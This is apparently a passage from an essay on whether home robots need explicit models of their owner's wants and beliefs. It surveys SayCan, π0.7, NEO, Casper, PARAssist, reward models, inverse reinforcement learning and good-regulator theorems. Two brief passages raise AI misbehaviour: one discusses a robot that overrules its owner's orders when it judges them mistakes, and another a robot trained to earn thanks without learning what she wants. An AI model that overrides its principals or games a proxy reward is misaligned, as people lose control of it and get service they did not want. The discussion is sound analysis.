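A third view is that a network trained on enough human language, behaviour and feedback will learn what people want, and that a robot can then act on what the network has learned, without axioms or a hand-built model of the mind. AssistanceZero's performance without its search encourages this view.

Logicians and supporters of inverse planning usually depend on someone to specify principles or options in advance. Hobbs and Gordon wrote an axiom for each principle about goals, and Baker and colleagues chose the three food trucks that their student might prefer. A language model instead learns from the great deal that people have already written about what they want and when. In *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022) tested a kitchen robot with a request from someone who had just worked out and wanted a drink and a snack. The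 robot chose water and an apple over, say, a soft drink and crisps, though nobody had given it a rule about what people want after exercise.

Learned models can also handle wants that are hard to put into words. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of how a neatly folded T-shirt looks. A designer would struggle to define this with predicates, but a network can learn it from pictures. McCarthy thought that wanting has no complete definition, and learning from examples doesn't require one.

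Robots can also handle a wider range of requests as language models improve. When Ahn and colleagues used the language model PaLM in their robot instead of FLAN, the robot chose the right steps for 84 per cent of requests rather than 70 per cent, without their writing any new rules about people.

These are good reasons to think a learned model can carry information about wants in far more situations than anyone could write axioms for. But Ana must also be able to correct the robot when it is wrong about her, and that depends on where the information is stored.

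### A language model that chooses among skills

The robot that Ahn and colleagues built, SayCan, has a fixed set of skills, such as finding a sponge or picking up a can. Each has a short description. To choose its next step, the robot gives every skill a score:

`score = P(description is the right next step | instruction) × P(skill succeeds | present situation)`

A language model supplies the first probability, and a network trained on attempts at the skills supplies the second. The robot performs the skill with the highest score, adds it to the language model's prompt, and repeats the process until "done" scores highest.

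Suppose Ana asks for coffee while the robot is standing at the cupboard. The language model might give "pick up the coffee" a probability of 0.6 and "go to the shelf" 0.3. But the coffee is out of reach, so picking it up has a 0.05 chance of success, while going to the shelf has a 0.9 chance. Multiplying the two numbers for each action gives scores of 0.03 and 0.27, so the robot goes to the shelf.

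Ahn and colleagues tested a robot on 101 instructions. In the mock kitchen where it had learned its skills, the robot chose the right steps 84 per cent of the time and carried them out successfully 74 per cent of the time. In a real office kitchen, the figures were 81 and 60 per cent. On long tasks it often stopped too early, for example after bringing one of two objects.

In SayCan, the information about Ana's wants is partly in the words of her request and partly in the language model's 540 billion adjustable numbers. A designer can read every skill's score to see what the robot is about to do and what it nearly did, but not what it has assumed about Ana.

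An extra step made some of this readable. The robot struggled with requests such as one for a snack that isn't an apple, so Ahn and colleagues had the language model first write a sentence about what the user had asked for and what the robot would bring. The model then scored the skills with that sentence in its *prompt*, the text it works from, so changing the sentence could change what the robot does.

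But SayCan keeps no record of what Ana has seen. If she asks on the day of the swap for what is in the cupboard, it will most likely bring her tea.

### Preferences written as sentences

A robot can also keep such sentences from one request to the next. *PARAssist* (Aliasghari and Nejat, 2026) describes an early example, TidyBot (2023), in which a language model turned a user's examples into general rules for sorting household objects. Suppose Ana tells such a robot that her blue mug and her white mug go on the shelf and the frying pan goes in the cupboard. The robot might write down that crockery goes on the shelf and pans go in the cupboard, and then put a bowl on the shelf.

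The rule sits in ordinary computer memory, outside the network. *Agentic Large Language Models* uses the word *harness* for the code around a language model that builds its prompts and tracks its state. The harness could store Ana's rule and add it to the prompt whenever the robot tidies up. Ana could read and change the rule if she wanted only mugs on the shelf.

Other designers put such preferences into the network itself. Aliasghari and Nejat mention LLM-Personalize (2025), in which researchers trained a language model further until its plans matched a user's preferences about where things go. Ana could correct a robot like this with more examples, but she could not look up what it had learned, and she would find it hard to tell whether her correction had changed anything else.

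### From camera images to movements

A *vision-language-action model* is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. Ai and colleagues at the company Physical Intelligence built one called π0.7. It takes in up to four camera views, the positions of the robot's joints and a prompt, and outputs the next 50 small movements, which last one second on most of their robots. The robot carries out 15 or 25 of them before the network predicts again.

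The training data include recordings of people operating robots, the robots' own attempts and videos of people doing tasks. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded movements more probable, given the images and the prompt. The movements of the people in the recordings reflect what they wanted, but the network learns to predict only the movements.

The prompt contains the task, such as cleaning the kitchen, and usually the next step, such as opening the fridge door. Another network writes that step, or a person says it. The prompt can also include generated pictures of how the scene should look shortly afterwards. A person can coach the robot through a new task by telling it each step, as the researchers did to get a sweet potato into an air fryer. The researchers can then use the coaching to train the network that writes the steps.

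Ana could therefore read and correct the current step. Whatever else the robot has learned about people's wants, such as that they like their coffee in a clean cup, is spread through the network, and only further training would change it. The text in the prompt is also a request or a step rather than a want. On the day of the swap, the prompt might contain Ana's exact words, "bring me what is in the cupboard", and the robot would have no separate record that she wants coffee.

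Models of this kind can also fail to follow instructions. Ai and colleagues say that if the robots in the recordings always do the same thing in a given scene, the model may copy them whatever the instruction. They tested this by asking for the reverse of what the recordings showed, such as putting the dishes in the rubbish and the rubbish in the container for dishes. Their new model did much better than its predecessors. A robot with the older weakness might bring Ana coffee every morning and seem to understand her, but still bring coffee when she asked for tea.

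### A home robot on sale

NEO, a humanoid robot for the home, uses a learned model called Redwood to control its walking and its hands together. According to Smartmania's Czech article *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, owners give it a schedule of chores by voice or in an app. For the first buyers, NEO can do only basic chores alone. For other tasks, they can book a session in which an employee of the manufacturer, 1X, steers the robot remotely while wearing a virtual-reality headset. In an early press test, NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge, with a person steering it the whole time.

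1X (2026) announced in April that its factory had begun full-scale production and that it planned to make its first deliveries to customers that year. In July, Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, judged that 1X's robot NEO still needed reliable autonomy before it could handle everyday chores. On 25 October, the Russian article *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (Компьютерра, 2026) reported that NEO was on sale for $20,000 but that an operator in a headset controlled it.

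During such a session, the operator judges what the owner wants. An operator who saw Ana frown at the tin of tea could work out what had happened and look for the coffee. 1X uses the sessions to train its model, so the network may pick up some of the operators' understanding. But NEO serving its owner well with an operator's help is not evidence that a learned model is enough.

### Casper: inferring the next step from a user's steering

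Someone who has difficulty moving around might steer a robot from her chair to fetch coffee. *CASPER* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that infers what the user is trying to do from how she steers, and offers to do it for her. In the paper's example, a user moves a jar of pasta towards both a laptop and a cooking pot. Even if the jar is closer to the laptop, she presumably means to pour the pasta into the pot.

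Casper works as follows:

1. A vision-language model, which is a language model that also takes images, lists what the user might do next. It leaves out steps that make no sense, such as putting something down when the gripper is empty.
2. The model receives images from the last stretch of steering, with arrows showing how the gripper moved, and picks one item from the list.
3. The system runs the second step several times in parallel. If enough of the answers agree, it suggests the action aloud. Otherwise it stays silent and the user keeps steering.
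4. The user accepts or rejects the suggestion by pressing a key. If she accepts, the robot uses one of eight built-in skills and then hands back control.

Liu and colleagues define an intent as a skill and a target object, such as pouring into the pot. This is close to an intention in the sense used here, but it covers only one step. Casper doesn't represent what the user wants the pasta for.

Thirteen able-bodied people used the robot to pour pasta, carry a toy to another room and get through several kinds of door. The researchers compared Casper with unassisted steering and with two earlier methods. HAT predicts the target from how close the gripper is to each object, and RBII applies Bayes' rule to the user's recent movements. Both methods were designed only for grasping, so Casper selected the skill for them and they selected the object.

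| Method | Tasks completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Casper | 88.9% | 218.5 s |
| Steering alone | 76.4% | 256.0 s |
| RBII | 45.0% | 253.1 s |
| HAT | 40.3% | 248.0 s |

Participants were also more satisfied with Casper than with any other method. However, they did not rate their own performance significantly higher than when they steered alone, perhaps because Casper sometimes guessed wrong.

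RBII's result supports using what a network has learned about people, but it gives little reason to stop estimating wants with Bayes' rule. The earlier methods relied on movement and had no common sense about objects. In one test, they predicted that the user would pour pasta into a box of sweetener because the gripper had moved closer to it. A prior that makes this very unlikely would help, and a language model could supply one. Liu and colleagues also tried a version of RBII with the choice rule from inverse planning, and it did about as well on average as the simpler version.

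Users complained that Casper was slow. Sometimes it inferred the right step but failed to carry it out, and left the robot in a position that was harder to steer from. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to test Casper with people who have motor or cognitive disabilities, and that it can't represent wants about *how* the robot moves. The agreement check can also fail, because several runs of one model can make the same mistake.

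Casper has no record of the user's beliefs, but she can hear and reject what it has inferred, which partly makes up for this. If Ana steers the gripper towards the tin in the cupboard and the robot offers to pick up the tea, she finds out about the swap.

### PARAssist: learning which tasks to take over

Aliasghari and Nejat's system, PARAssist, deals with vague requests such as "help me with the laundry". It learns which kinds of task a person likes to hand over by comparing the tasks she does herself with those she asks the robot to do. In the home version, a vision-language model rates each task as low (0), medium (1) or high (2) on 15 demands, including lifting, reaching overhead, bending and memory.

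The ratings go into a *logistic regression*, a formula with a weight for each demand:

`P(wants help) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w₁x₁ + … + w₁₅x₁₅)))`

Each *x* is a rating, each *w* is a weight and *b* is a constant. Before each new request, PARAssist fits the weights and the constant to the past week, so that tasks the person asked for get high probabilities and tasks she did herself get low ones. When she makes a vague request, the vision-language model proposes ten tasks and scores how relevant each is to what she has been doing. PARAssist multiplies each task's relevance by its probability from the formula and suggests the tasks with the highest results.

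Suppose Ana makes her own breakfast but asks the robot for things on high shelves. The fitted constant might be −3 and the weight for reaching overhead 2, with the other weights at zero. A task with a high reach then gets 1 / (1 + exp(−1)) = 0.73, and one with no reach gets 0.05. If she says "help me with breakfast", filling the kettle might have a relevance of 0.9 and getting coffee from a high shelf 0.6. Multiplying each relevance by the task's value gives about 0.04 for the kettle and 0.44 for the coffee, so the robot offers to get the coffee.

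The researchers tested PARAssist on videos of a person at home in three scenarios. In each, the person avoided one action (reaching high, bending down or heavy lifting) and asked the robot for help with tasks that required it. The person then went to the washing machine and asked for help with the laundry. A suggestion counted as good if it involved that action and helped get the machine started. At least one of the top two suggestions was good in 9 of 10 trials for reaching, and in all 10 for bending and for lifting. PARAssist took about a minute to produce the suggestions. A faster setting took 20 to 24 seconds, but succeeded in 8 trials for reaching, 10 for bending and 7 for lifting.

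Aliasghari and Nejat compared PARAssist only with versions of itself that lacked some part. Without the preference formula, both of the top two suggestions involved the wrong demand in 7 of 10 reaching trials and 6 of 10 lifting trials. Without the person's history, the first suggestion did nothing to get the machine started in 4 of the 10 reaching trials. They also tried the system on a physical robot, with a team member playing a university receptionist, but have not yet done a user study. The results show that PARAssist can find a pattern researchers planted, which is easier than finding out what a real owner wants.

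Some of its suggestions were impossible, and the researchers suspect it can't judge weights well from images. It also checks what the person is doing only every few seconds, so it can miss her pressing a button and offer to do something she has already done.

Anyone can read PARAssist's weights, and a programmer could change them. If Ana's sore shoulder gets better, PARAssist stops using the old evidence after a week. But the formula treats all tasks with the same ratings alike. If Ana loves watering her plants and hates dusting, and both take the same effort, it can't learn to offer only the dusting.

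### Fitting a reward model to ratings

A *reward model* is a network that learns from people's ratings to predict how good they will find an outcome. The ratings are often choices between pairs. Aliasghari and Nejat mention a 2017 study in which a program learned a user's preferred driving style in this way. The usual method has these steps:

1. Show a person two outcomes, A and B, and record which she prefers.
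2. Have the network give each outcome a number, *r*.
3. Calculate how probable her choice was, using `P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))`.
4. Adjust the network to make the recorded choices more probable, and repeat this for many pairs.
5. Train the robot to act in ways that get high numbers.

If Ana picks coffee over tea in nine of ten comparisons, the best fit scores coffee 2.2 higher than tea, because the formula then gives a probability of 0.9 that she picks coffee. The formula is the choice rule from inverse planning with β = 1, applied to her stated preferences instead of her movements. Only the difference matters, so scores of 102.2 and 100 would fit as well as 2.2 and 0.

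What the model can learn depends on its inputs. Suppose Ana picks coffee over tea in nine of ten comparisons in the morning but only one of ten at night. If the network receives the time of day, it can score coffee 2.2 higher than tea in the morning and 2.2 lower at night. Without the time, its data contain ten choices of each drink, so it gives them equal scores, as if she had no preference.

Ratings may also measure something other than the owner's wants. During training of SayCan's skills, three people watched a video of each attempt, and the robot got a reward of 1 if at least two agreed that it had followed the instruction. For π0.7, people rated the quality of recordings from 1 to 5. The prompt included these ratings during training and now always specifies a 5. The robot therefore aims for work those people considered good, which may not be what Ana likes.

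A reward model fitted to Ana's own ratings carries information about her wants, since different wants would have led to different ratings. A designer can use the model to score outcomes she has never rated. But unlike McCarthy's logic, it has no statement "Ana wants coffee" that the robot could combine with a statement of her false belief.

Ana's beliefs can also distort her ratings. Suppose she watches a video of the robot handing her a tin and rates it highly because she thinks the tin contains coffee. If it contains tea, the model learns that handing her tea is good. When she finds out, the model has no single entry to correct, so someone has to replace the misleading ratings and retrain it. With McCarthy's notation, the robot could change its record of her belief and leave its record of her want unchanged.

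### Whether written preferences are explicit wants

These designs contain many explicit representations, although the view was meant to do without them. SayCan's explanation, TidyBot's sorting rules and Casper's suggested action are separate items that a program can inspect and change. A file containing the sentence "Ana wants coffee after work" is close to what Haas proposed, but in English instead of his notation. Critics can argue that designers have only moved explicit wants from the network to the prompt.

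Supporters can reply that storing a sentence is different from reasoning over it by stated rules. Suppose the robot has stored the sentences "Ana wants coffee after work" and "Ana avoids coffee late at night", and she comes home from work at half past nine. A language model given both sentences might suggest decaffeinated coffee or hot chocolate, suggestions that Wassel and Thomason's default rules could not have produced. No stated rule determines how the model combines the sentences, and none imposes closure under consequence, so the system avoids that too.

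This reply describes the systems correctly, except that PARAssist combines its scores by a stated formula. But without rules, nothing guarantees that a stored sentence will affect what the robot does. When a user asked SayCan for a snack that wasn't an apple, the robot had trouble with the condition even though it was in the prompt. Researchers have also tested whether language models use the beliefs they can report.

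If Ana corrects a sentence in her robot's memory, the designer has to try the correction in many situations to find out whether it works. In PARAssist, by contrast, setting the weight for reaching overhead to zero changes the preference score by an amount that anyone can calculate. But the ratings in the formula still come from a network, and nobody can predict those in the same way.

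## The view that a robot need not model wants at all

An automatic door opens for people who want to go through it, using only a sensor and a motor. Its designer knew that people who walk up to a shop door usually want to come in, so the door doesn't have to infer what each customer wants. It sometimes opens for someone who has only stopped to read a poster, but people don't take this error as evidence that the door needs a theory of mind.

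A household robot might serve its owner in much the same way. It could have habits that suit her, follow her instructions, or keep to the rules of its job. Such a robot would be cheaper to build than one that models her wants, and it could not act on a mistaken model of them.

### Habits that suit the owner

*Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) describes mobile robots that worked unsupervised in ordinary offices. Brooks built them from *activity producers* instead of units that pass representations to one another. Activity producers run in parallel, connect sensing directly to action and exchange little with each other.

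Suppose a kitchen robot has three behaviours. One stops it before it hits anything, one makes it follow anyone carrying a heavy bag, and one makes it open a cupboard when someone with full hands stops in front of the cupboard. When Ana comes home with the shopping, the robot follows her and opens the cupboard. Her flatmate might say that it wants to help her put the food away, but nothing in the robot stands for food, helping or Ana's wants. Brooks held that such a robot is a collection of competing behaviours and that only the observer attributes a central representation or central control to it, in a passage quoted in the blog post *Brooks and a robot having a hug* (2013).

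Brooks was less extreme than his title, *Intelligence without Representation*, suggests. A later history of his work, which has the same title, quotes him telling critics that a robot may contain partial models of the world. He rejected explicit goals inside the machine, so his robot could have a rough map of the kitchen but not a stored goal that Ana should have coffee.

In *Brainstorms* (1978), Daniel Dennett described a programmer who complained that a rival's chess program thought it should get its queen out early. The remark could help opponents predict its play, but no item in the program meant anything like "get the queen out early". The habit was a by-product of everything else the program did when it chose a move.

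McCarthy accepted much of this. He wrote that if we have the complete text of a program, we can find out what it will do by simulating it and its surroundings, without any concept of belief. He recommended mental descriptions for observers who lack the information or time to do this, but the machine itself can run without them.

In the kitchen, however, the robot is also an observer. It has to anticipate what Ana will do, and nobody has a complete description of how her mind works. Dennett's example shows that a robot could behave as if it wanted her to have coffee without storing that goal, but not that it could tell which drink she wants today.

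*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) summarises Brooks's position as the claim that the world is its own best model. This works for finding the coffee, because the robot can look at the shelf. But it can't look anywhere to see where Ana *thinks* the coffee is, so it needs some memory of who saw what.

### A climate controller that ignores beliefs

The home climate controller that McCarthy imagined in *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* stores only people's tastes and discomforts. When several people are in a room, it compromises between their preferences, taking into account who most recently had to put up with a climate they dislike.

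McCarthy gave no formula, but a weighted average would work. If Grandpa likes 24 degrees and a child likes 20, equal weights give 22. If the child has been too warm all morning, the controller might give her preference three times the weight of his, for a target of 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 24 = 21 degrees.

The stored temperatures are a simple, explicit model of what people want, but the controller has no model of what they believe. It can manage without one because Grandpa is comfortable at 24 degrees whether or not he thinks the heating is on. The controller also adjusts the temperature itself, so it doesn't have to predict what he will do. The family can correct it, as in McCarthy's examples "Tell it I like it hotter", which changes a stored preference, and "Tell it Grandpa's not here now", which changes a stored fact.

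A heating controller would go wrong if it tried to learn preferences from what people do. Suppose a child comes in from the snow wanting the room at 20 degrees, and turns the dial to 28 because she thinks this will heat it faster. A controller that recorded 28 as her preference would overheat the room for days. To avoid the mistake, it would have to consider what she believes about heating.

McCarthy also imagined that the manufacturer might adjust the compromises by social rank, judged from how loudly people speak. A rule like this could suit most families but fail in one where Grandpa shouts because he is hard of hearing. The designer has guessed what the family wants, and the controller cannot detect that the guess is wrong.

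### Obedience and its price

A robot could follow orders without a model of what its owner wants. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) observe that a coffee robot that ignored orders for coffee would be hard to sell. They compare a robot that always obeys with one that treats orders as evidence of what a person wants and then does what seems best for that person.

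In their model, a person gives an order at each step and the robot decides whether to follow it. Each action has *features*, such as how hot or how strong a drink is. The person gives each feature a fixed weight, and an action's value is the weighted sum of its features. Only she knows the weights. As in inverse planning, she usually chooses what is best for her but sometimes makes a mistake.

Milli and colleagues proved that the best possible robot never does worse on average than an obedient one, and that the two behave identically only if the person never makes mistakes. Suppose Ana orders the wrong drink one time in ten, and the robot estimates from her past orders that she prefers coffee with probability 0.95. Today she orders tea. The weight for her preferring coffee and ordering tea by mistake is 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095, and the weight for her preferring tea is 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045. The probability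 that she prefers coffee is therefore 0.095 / 0.14, or about 0.68, so the robot overrules her. If she never made mistakes, the first weight would be zero and the robot would bring tea.

An owner might not welcome this. The model's weights never change, so if Ana asked for tea for the first time in months, a robot built on the model would treat her request as a slip of the tongue.

The proof also assumes that the robot knows which features matter. Milli and colleagues give an example with three actions, which we can recast as bringing a small, medium or large cup of coffee. If the only feature is the amount of coffee, a weighted sum makes either the largest or the smallest cup best, unless Ana is indifferent. The robot will therefore never bring the medium cup, however often she asks for it.

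In simulations with ten possible actions and ten features, a robot that lacked some features could do worse than an obedient one. A robot with extra, irrelevant features did better than the obedient robot, and it obeyed more often than a robot with exactly the right features. Milli and colleagues therefore suggest giving robots too many features rather than too few.

Milli and colleagues also found a way for a robot to detect that it lacks a feature it needs to model the person's wants. The robot obeys the first ten orders whatever they are, and checks whether it would have followed each one if that order had been its only evidence about what the person wants. With the right features and a suitable method of estimation, the answer is nearly always yes. If the answer is often no, the robot probably lacks a feature and should keep obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than the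 original when features were missing, and just as well when none were. The paper concludes that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience.

Their model does not represent false beliefs. It assumes that the person sees the true state of the world and makes mistakes at random. On the day of the swap, Ana's request for what is in the cupboard amounts to an order for tea. With the numbers above, the robot would treat the request as a slip and bring coffee, which is the right drink, without any record of what she believes.

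But suppose Ana asks again before the coffee arrives. She makes the same request because her belief hasn't changed. The robot counts it as a second, independent order for tea, so the probability that she prefers coffee falls from 0.68 to 0.19, and the robot now brings tea. A false belief produces the same error every time, so a robot that expects random errors will eventually mistake the repeated error for a preference.

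### The norms of an assistant

A defender of obedience can reply that no sensible person follows orders so literally. A good waiter who knows that the kitchen has changed the soup tells each customer before taking the order. He does this because it is part of his job, and he needs no theory of what any particular customer wants.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) develops this idea for AI systems, proposing that a system serving one person in a particular role should meet the standards appropriate to that role. A general-purpose assistant should therefore aim at the ideal of a good assistant rather than the preferences of the person it serves. The paper adds that many existing methods already work this way, although their users describe them as learning preferences. When people rate a language model's answers for training, they usually judge whether an answer meets the standards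 for the task, not whether they would want it themselves. Similarly, the people who watched videos of SayCan's skills judged whether the robot had followed its instruction.

Somebody has to choose the norms. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) recommends principles that the affected people would agree to after deliberating fairly, and allows that different kinds of AI system may need different ones. Ana and her flatmate might agree on this rule for their kitchen robot: *if something has moved while a person was out, tell her when she comes in.*

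The rule handles the swap well. Ana hears that the coffee is now on the shelf and the tea in the cupboard, and then either fetches her drink or asks for it by name. The robot needs to know only that she was out. With the values used earlier, the right drink is worth 1 to her, guessing from her walk to the cupboard is worth 0.48, and asking her is worth 0.8. If listening to the announcement subtracts 0.1, telling her is worth 0.9, whichever drink she wants. The robot would then do better by telling her than by guessing or asking, without estimating anything about her wants.

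This is the view's best result in Ana's kitchen, and it depends on few things having moved. If forty things have moved since the morning, announcing them all subtracts 4. The flatmates could limit the rule to things that matter to the person, but the robot would then need to know what matters to her.

Other norms of a good assistant have the same difficulty. "Don't interrupt needlessly" and "offer help when it would be welcome" are rules about conduct, but the robot needs some idea of what the person is trying to do in order to apply them. Role norms can replace a model of wants where a simple rule covers the case. In other cases they govern what the robot uses such a model for. If Ana wants coffee at eleven at night, that might be a reason to bring it, to mention that there is decaffeinated, or to keep quiet, and her wants alone may not determine what a good assistant should do.

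### Must a good regulator be a model?

Some researchers argue on mathematical grounds that a successful robot needs a model. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to have shown that anyone who designs a control system must build a model. If Ana is part of what the robot has to deal with, the robot might therefore seem to need a model of her.

They considered a system in which various events occur, a regulator that responds to them, and outcomes that depend on both. They assumed that each event has a fixed probability, and called regulation successful when the outcomes vary as little as possible, as measured by entropy. The proof has two steps:

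1. Take a regulator that does as well as possible, and pick any event. Suppose its responses to that event sometimes lead to different outcomes. By using one response more and another less, it could make the outcomes less varied, so it was not doing as well as possible after all. All its responses to the event must therefore lead to the same outcome.
2. Keep one of those responses and drop the others. The outcomes stay the same, and the regulator now has exactly one response to each event.

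Conant and Ashby called a regulator a "model" if the event determines its response. They acknowledged that other regulators can do equally well without being models, but called them unnecessarily complex.

In the kitchen, the event is whether Ana wants coffee or tea, the response is what the robot brings, and the outcome is whether she gets the drink she wants. A robot that always brings the right drink fits the theorem, and its actions carry information about what she wants. But a robot that brings both drinks on a tray every day also fits the theorem, because Ana always gets the drink she wants, even though the robot does the same thing whichever one that is. Richens and colleagues object more generally that the regulator's response could be a constant, which is hardly a model of anything. Even a robot that always brought the wrong drink would count as successful, because its outcomes never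 vary.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proved a more general theorem by changing what counts as a model. They assume that time passes in steps and nothing happens at random. A regulator is good if, given a suitable start, it keeps itself and its surroundings within a set of good states forever. They proved that an observer can always interpret such a regulator as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them consistently as it acts and senses.

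The regulator's internal state determines which beliefs an observer can attribute to it. Suppose a robot has two internal states and, while all goes well, is in the first when Ana wants coffee and in the second when she wants tea. When it is in the first state, an observer can say that it believes she wants coffee. The robot with the tray needs only one internal state, which is the same whichever drink she wants, so an observer can say only that it believes she wants coffee or tea.

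Virgo and colleagues say their theorem applies to a doorstop, but the interpretation is trivial because the doorstop's "belief" never changes, whereas a detective's beliefs change with each clue. The authors also stress that the observer chooses the interpretation, much as Brooks said about central control. The theorem therefore gives a designer no reason to store Ana's wants as separate items.

### What a general agent must know

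Richens and colleagues proved a stronger result about robots that can pursue many different goals. By a *world model* they mean an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from each state of the world to each other state. They assume that:

- the world has finitely many states, and some sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other;
- the probabilities do not change over time;
- the agent sees the whole state, has at least two actions to choose from and does not act at random;
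- someone gives the agent goals, each of which can be a sequence of up to *n* sub-goals or a choice between such sequences;
- for every goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

They then show how to extract a world model from the agent's choices alone. Suppose we want to know how often a robot's attempts to open a stiff jar succeed. We give it a choice between two goals, succeeding at most *r* times in 100 tries or succeeding more than *r* times. The two goals begin with different actions, so the robot's first action shows which one it considers easier. If an ideal robot chooses "more than 69" when *r* is 69 but "at most 70" when *r* is 70, its chance of opening the jar on each try is about 0.7.

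For a true probability *P*, the error in the estimate is at most:

`√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))`

If *P* is 0.7, *n* is 101 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.07. The error shrinks as the agent becomes more reliable or can handle longer goals. Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. It recovered the probabilities with a low average error even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

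They take this as an answer to Brooks, since an agent that can reach many distant goals must learn how its world works. But they also proved that an agent concerned only with the next state needs no world model. A robot that opens cupboards for people with full hands could be such an agent.

The theorem also allows for robots that don't model wants. Its agents receive their goals from outside, as an obedient robot does. If Ana's robot can usually do any of the many things she might tell it to do in the kitchen, it must carry information about jars, doors and kettles, but it need not carry any about why she gave the order. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) likewise points out that a world model doesn't have to capture every aspect of the environment.

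A robot has to predict what people will do when its goal depends on them. If Ana tells the robot to get her flatmate to put the coffee back, it has to know how likely he is to agree. It could estimate this from patterns in his behaviour, without modelling what he wants. But if he agrees when he wants to please Ana and refuses when he wants to go to bed, a robot that is good at such errands must respond to something that differs between the two cases.

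The owner's wants are hidden, though, and Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent sees everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes this assumption and also allows agents that act at random, provided δ is below one half. The extended result applies to hidden states as long as the goals are about the true state of the world, so an agent may achieve a goal without knowing it. The result does not hold if the goals are about what the agent observes.

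This distinction matters for an assistant because designers usually have to train and test robots on what they can observe. The goal "Ana has the drink she wants" is about a hidden state, while "Ana says thank you" is about something the robot hears. A robot trained on the second goal could become very good at being thanked without knowing what she wanted. Cifuentes also notes that the best strategy in the proof moves mostly at random, with no time limit, and that a penalty for delay might make the result false. The result may therefore not apply to Ana's robot, since she wants her coffee this evening.

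Even if all the assumptions held for a robot and its owner, the model would not have to be explicit. Richens and colleagues proved that the agent's choices encode the model, but they say this doesn't show whether the agent uses it to plan. Recovering the model would require presenting the robot with a long series of carefully chosen goals and recording its first move each time. Ana could not open the robot's memory, find the entry for what she believes about the cupboard and correct it.

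## How far wants can be inferred from behaviour

When no simple rule covers the case, a robot needs information about what its owner wants, and most of its evidence is her behaviour. Watching her for longer helps only up to a point, because some differences between wants never show in behaviour, and others show only if the robot already knows how well she pursues what she wants. To keep these problems separate from the swap, suppose at first that the coffee is still in the cupboard and that Ana knows it.

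### Different rewards, same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning usually finds many reward functions that explain the same behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described all the reward functions under which a given way of behaving is optimal. These always include the function that gives zero reward to everything, because every way of behaving is optimal under it, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. If nothing matters to Ana, walking to the cupboard is as good as anything else she could do.

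Ng and Russell remedied this by choosing the function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the largest margin. This excludes the zero function, whose margin is zero. But the method assumes that Ana always does what is best for her, and it exaggerates her wants. If she chooses coffee over tea, it ranks a function that scores them 10 and 0 above one that scores them 10 and 9, although she may like coffee only slightly better. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar criticism, that margin methods treat the observed behaviour as clearly better than the alternatives.

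The choice rule from inverse planning provides another way to reject the zero function. The zero function gives all actions the same value, so under the rule they would be equally likely. If Ana goes to the cupboard on nine evenings out of ten and to the shelf on the other, the robot can reject the zero function.

Other functions survive. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), behaviour fixes a reward function only up to a *potential*, however much of it the robot sees. A potential Φ is a number attached to each state of the world, and it changes the reward for each step like this:

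`new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(present state)`

Here γ is the discount factor, which we can set to 1 for simplicity. Suppose returning to the living room with coffee is worth 10 to Ana and walking about is worth nothing. If the kitchen has a potential of 4 and the living room 0, the new function makes entering the kitchen worth 4, returning with coffee worth 6, and returning without it worth −4. A trip for coffee still adds up to 10, and a trip without it to 0. Ana would make the same trips under both functions, so the robot can't tell from them whether she likes arriving in the kitchen and dislikes leaving it.

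Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) showed in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that if a person follows the choice rule, even unlimited observation leaves two things unknown: the potential, and how the value of an action divides among its possible results. Suppose Ana gets her drinks only by asking her flatmate, who reaches into the cupboard without looking and takes out coffee half the time and tea half the time. Asking is worth 6 on average whether coffee is worth 10 and tea 2 or coffee is worth 2 and tea 10, so her requests are equally good evidence for both.

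This does no harm as long as circumstances stay the same, because the same actions are best under both functions. It matters when circumstances change. If the flatmate starts to look and finds coffee nine times out of ten, asking is worth 9.2 under the first function and 2.8 under the second. Skalse and colleagues proved that wherever the probabilities of an action's results have changed, a function that fits all the old behaviour may give that action any value. The proof requires that rewards can depend on an action's result as well as on the action.

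An assistant changes its owner's circumstances by doing its job. Before the robot arrived, Ana had to fetch her own coffee if she wanted it in the living room. Her trips show that coffee is worth the walk to her, but not whether she would like someone to bring it or enjoys the break.

A robot can infer more about what its owner, Ana, wants by watching her in varied circumstances. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2022 proof that a reward function learned from several environments will carry over to a new environment, even if it is not fully identified, provided the environments differ enough in how actions lead to results. To use this result, the robot has to assume that Ana's wants are the same in every environment and know how they lead to her actions.

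### Trading wants against competence

Suppose it doesn't know that. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a pair, made up of a reward function and a *planner*. The planner is whatever turns the reward function into behaviour, and it includes all her skill, biases and mistakes. Someone who watches her sees only the behaviour. Here are three pairs that send Ana to the cupboard:

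| Explanation | Value of going to the cupboard | Value of staying put | How Ana chooses | What would serve her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible planner | 1 | 0 | She does what has the highest value. | Bring coffee. |
| Perverse planner | −1 | 0 | She does what has the lowest value. | Keep coffee away from her. |
| Habit | 0 | 0 | She goes to the cupboard whatever the values are. | Nothing in particular. |

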